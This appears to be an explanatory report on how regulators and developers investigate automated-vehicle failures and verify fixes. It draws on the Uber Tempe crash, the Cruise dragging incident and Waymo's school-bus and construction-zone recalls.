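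Investigators first save the sensor recordings, logs, messages from remote staff and a copy of the exact software that was driving, before the vehicle overwrites them. They then reconstruct what the ADS detected, predicted and chose, and compare this with each subclaim. If the vehicle passed the van at 30 mph, the subclaim about speed was wrong for that street. If it passed at 20 mph, braked promptly and still hit someone who stepped out 2 metres ahead, every subclaim may be true, because the developer had accepted that a few such collisions would happen.

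When a subclaim turns out to be false, the developer has to find out why the evidence, such as the speed logs from narrow streets, seemed to support it. The developer then corrects the vehicle, narrows the ODD or withdraws the claim, and checks which other parts of the safety case relied on the same evidence.

### What the vehicle records and the maker reports

Without a human driver, the ADS may be the only source of information about a collision, as SAE's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out. The new UN rules therefore require a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it stores time-stamped events, such as switching the ADS on, leaving the ODD or starting a fallback manoeuvre. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors. GlobalAutoRegs'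 *ADS* (2026) notes that the experts who drafted the recorder rules agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Draft guidance from UNECE would make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard.

TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, describes how investigators can use such data to establish who was in control and whether the ADS followed the right fallback procedure. At 30 mph, 7 seconds of images cover about 94 metres, which is enough to show that the vehicle did not slow for the van, but not why. To find out why a learned system behaved this way, engineers have to run the recording through the same version of the network, then vary the recording and run it again. This may not reproduce the decision if the network also used lidar data, or retained information from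 earlier images, that the recorder did not keep.

Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving. A proposal for the guidance, published by UNECE, would count performance limitations as reportable if they affect the ADS's ability to drive within its ODD and present an unreasonable risk. A developer could therefore have to report dangerous driving behaviour before it causes a crash. In October 2026, however, British officials called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

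The same month, the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, and indicators that warn of danger before anyone is hurt. It tested two of the indicators on American recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Neither indicator would give much warning of a pedestrian hidden behind a van, because there is no distance to measure until the person appears.

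American rules focus on crashes. Under NHTSA's reporting order, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to the Federal Register. The order does not require them to report a vehicle that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel but was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the ADS's decisions in its November 2019 report, using data that Uber supplied:

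| Seconds before impact | The ADS classified Herzberg as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the vehicle's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in its path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and "other" by turns | Not in its path |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Not in its path |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Partly in its path, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in its path, but it delayed acting for a second |
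| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the object's earlier movements, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because the software raised too many false alarms, and expected the operator to act in the meantime. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked hard as soon as it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her, but at less than 20 mph by a rough calculation.

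This log is a faithful explanation because the ADS used these classifications and predictions to choose its path. It explains why the ADS responded late, but not why the perception software misclassified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

An analysis under ISO 26262 could have missed the problem, since the software largely did what its designers intended. ISO 21448, which ISO had not yet published in 2018, calls for a search for triggering conditions. That search should have caught the problem, because the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, as the NTSB found. An audit of safety management would have found more basic gaps. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no safety plan. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked whether operators were watching the road.

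Uber had no published safety case at the time, but its testing depended on the false claim that an operator would catch the ADS's mistakes. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The one-second delay before braking made relying on the operator far more dangerous, because the operator was the only protection during that time.

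### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The most detailed public account is a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Using the vehicle's logs and video, Exponent found that the ADS had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic. A camera still showed the woman's legs, but the ADS did not track her as a person. It stopped again only because it detected a problem with the motion of one wheel.

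Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the claim that it would reduce the risk after this collision was false. An ISO 21448 analysis should have covered the fallback manoeuvre itself as a possible hazard to anyone under or beside the vehicle. Road testing was unlikely to expose the error. In its recall report for 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver.

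Cruise also failed to give regulators a full account of the crash. At meetings the next day, its staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the dragging, and staff did not mention it. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports, and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

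Any claim in Cruise's safety case that the company reports incidents fully was therefore also false. An auditor could have confirmed that Cruise had a reporting procedure without foreseeing how its staff would act under pressure.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's vehicles repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of one such event. In the opening notice, *Investigation*, the agency judged it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

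Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a company notifies the agency of a defect. The ADS had long included a feature that moves the vehicle out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. Because of this change, the ADS sometimes determined that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

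Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers identified the cause in October. The company decided on an urgent correction on 30 October and had installed it throughout the fleet by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event.

The Austin school district meanwhile asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. Five of the incidents the district recorded came after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would pause, had a software fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to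 fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody on board was the first to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the ADS then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, but a competent and careful driver would have waited.

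On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports. The public counts differ in what they cover:

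| Who counted | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 citations that it linked to the defect | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 19 incidents | Start of the school year to late November 2025 |
| Atlanta public schools | 6 incidents | Not given |
| NHTSA | Confidential total, most of it after the fix | Not given |

Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the Austin figure at 20 by early January. If Waymo's 12 citations were for 12 separate incidents and NHTSA counted them all, at least 13 more must have followed the fix. The rate per bus encountered may still have fallen a great deal, because the period before the fix lasted about two months and the period after it almost a year, during which the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. But "no citations since March" covers the summer holidays, when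 few school buses run, and a violation is cited only if a camera records it or an officer sees it.

The January incident also had a different immediate cause from the one given in the recall report. Waymo had changed how the ADS prioritises between waiting and clearing the way, which does not protect against a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Two months before the incident, in November 2025, Waymo had announced that its remote assistance had passed an audit by TÜV SÜD. Good training makes mistakes rarer, but a safety case also has to cover what the vehicle does after one. For instance, the ADS could wait while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, or request an answer from a second person.

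A stopped school bus is a familiar situation with a clear legal rule, so the hazard from the original defect was foreseeable. Repeating simulated school-bus stops before the August release could have exposed the defect, provided that the simulations ran long enough for the vehicle to judge that it was in the way. The false claims were that the ADS stays stopped until the bus's signals are off, and that Waymo's release process catches changes that break such behaviour. The second claim matters more because Waymo relies on that process when it combines mileage from many software versions.

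NHTSA also demanded explanations of individual decisions, which none of the approval rules require. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked for video of each incident beside synchronised images of the ADS's planned path and its predictions about other road users. It also asked for a brief explanation of each decision that led to a collision or a possible traffic violation, with extra views of perception and planning if the video was not clear enough. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. Waymo's published explanation, that the ADS calculated that it was in the way, is consistent with the timing of the August release. Outsiders cannot check whether this explanation accounts for every incident, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later ones.

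### Road works, floods and a child near a school

Waymo handled a later defect more cautiously. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in April 2026 in which Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve their response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed motorway trips on 25 June.

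The first set of measures had not removed the defect, but narrowing the ODD protected passengers and road workers from it while engineers worked on the second set. Waymo handled flooded roads similarly, tightening its weather limits while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. It could also have paused service near Austin's schools for a few hours a day.

The construction-zone and school-bus defects both arose partly because a rule that was reasonable on its own overrode a more important one. The ADS entered some construction zones because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and it passed school buses because it gave too much priority to keeping out of the way. Developers who test each rule separately can miss such conflicts.

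A third case closely resembles the pedestrian at dusk. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. Waymo said the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January in response to a report under the crash reporting order (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency wanted to know whether the vehicle had been cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time, which a log of the braking alone cannot show.

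These incidents may also lead to new standards. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A test with a stopped school bus would be easy to specify, but manufacturers could prepare for that exact test, so the bus, the traffic and the waiting time would have to vary enough to prevent this.

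### Showing that a fix works

Engineers usually begin by running the corrected software on the event that exposed the fault. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The corrected software must pass this test, but passing is weak evidence because the engineers knew which event it had to handle. They should also test it with changes to the pedestrian's clothing and to the speed, lighting and angle, and have someone else choose some of the scenes.

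A fix can also create the opposite fault. Uber removed its one-second delay, which was meant to prevent unnecessary braking. If the perception software had still raised as many false alarms, the new version might have stopped suddenly in front of other traffic. A Waymo vehicle that always waits for a school bus could block an ambulance behind it. The developer therefore has to set a limit for each kind of error and test the new version against both limits.

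The developer then releases the update gradually, starting with a few vehicles, while engineers watch the safety performance indicators. How long the release takes depends on how rare the failure was. Suppose the old software drove on in one of every 200 encounters with a stopped bus, and the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 2,000. That takes about 6,000 encounters without a violation. A large fleet might record that many within weeks during term time, but hardly any in July. Until the developer has this evidence, it can claim that the fix works in simulation and should keep any restriction on the ODD in place.

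To measure the result, the developer needs to count every encounter with a stopped bus, not just those that led to a citation or complaint. It also needs people to review a random sample of the video, including drives in which the ADS recorded no bus.

### When an update reopens the case

In countries that use UN type approval, Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to manage software updates through an audited process and to contact the approval authority before releasing one that could affect an approved system. The draft guidance on the new rules links occurrence reports to analysis, updates and continuous improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The European Commission wants to go further and explicitly link investigators' findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. It has also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole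 fleet. In the United States, a company can change the software before it files the recall, as Waymo did in the school bus case.

Reassessing the whole safety case after every update would make frequent corrections impractical, and delaying a correction also costs safety. A developer can limit the work by recording which claims depend on which parts of the system:

| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
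| Corrected map of one street | Claims that rely on that part of the map |
| New priority between two planning rules | Every situation in which either rule applies, especially those where they conflict |
| Retrained perception or prediction network | All claims supported by tests or road data from the old version |
| New city, season or type of road | The ODD, the estimated encounter rates and the coverage of the tests |
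| New question for remote assistants | How often they answer wrongly, and what the vehicle does when they do |

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much the developer has to reassess. An engineer working on prediction would have seen Waymo's August release as an improvement in prediction, and might not have thought of school buses. The developer has to trace every function that uses the predictions, including the one that clears the way for buses, and repeat its tests. If the developer retrains an end-to-end network, it has to reassess nearly every claim about how the vehicle drives.

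A claim in the safety case can become false even if the software stays the same, for example when school buses get a new type of stop arm, a delivery firm introduces mirrored vans or a season brings unusually heavy rain. The developer should therefore also set conditions for reopening the case when there has been no software update, such as an indicator above its limit, a cluster of similar complaints or a crash in another company's fleet that the developer's own vehicles might repeat.
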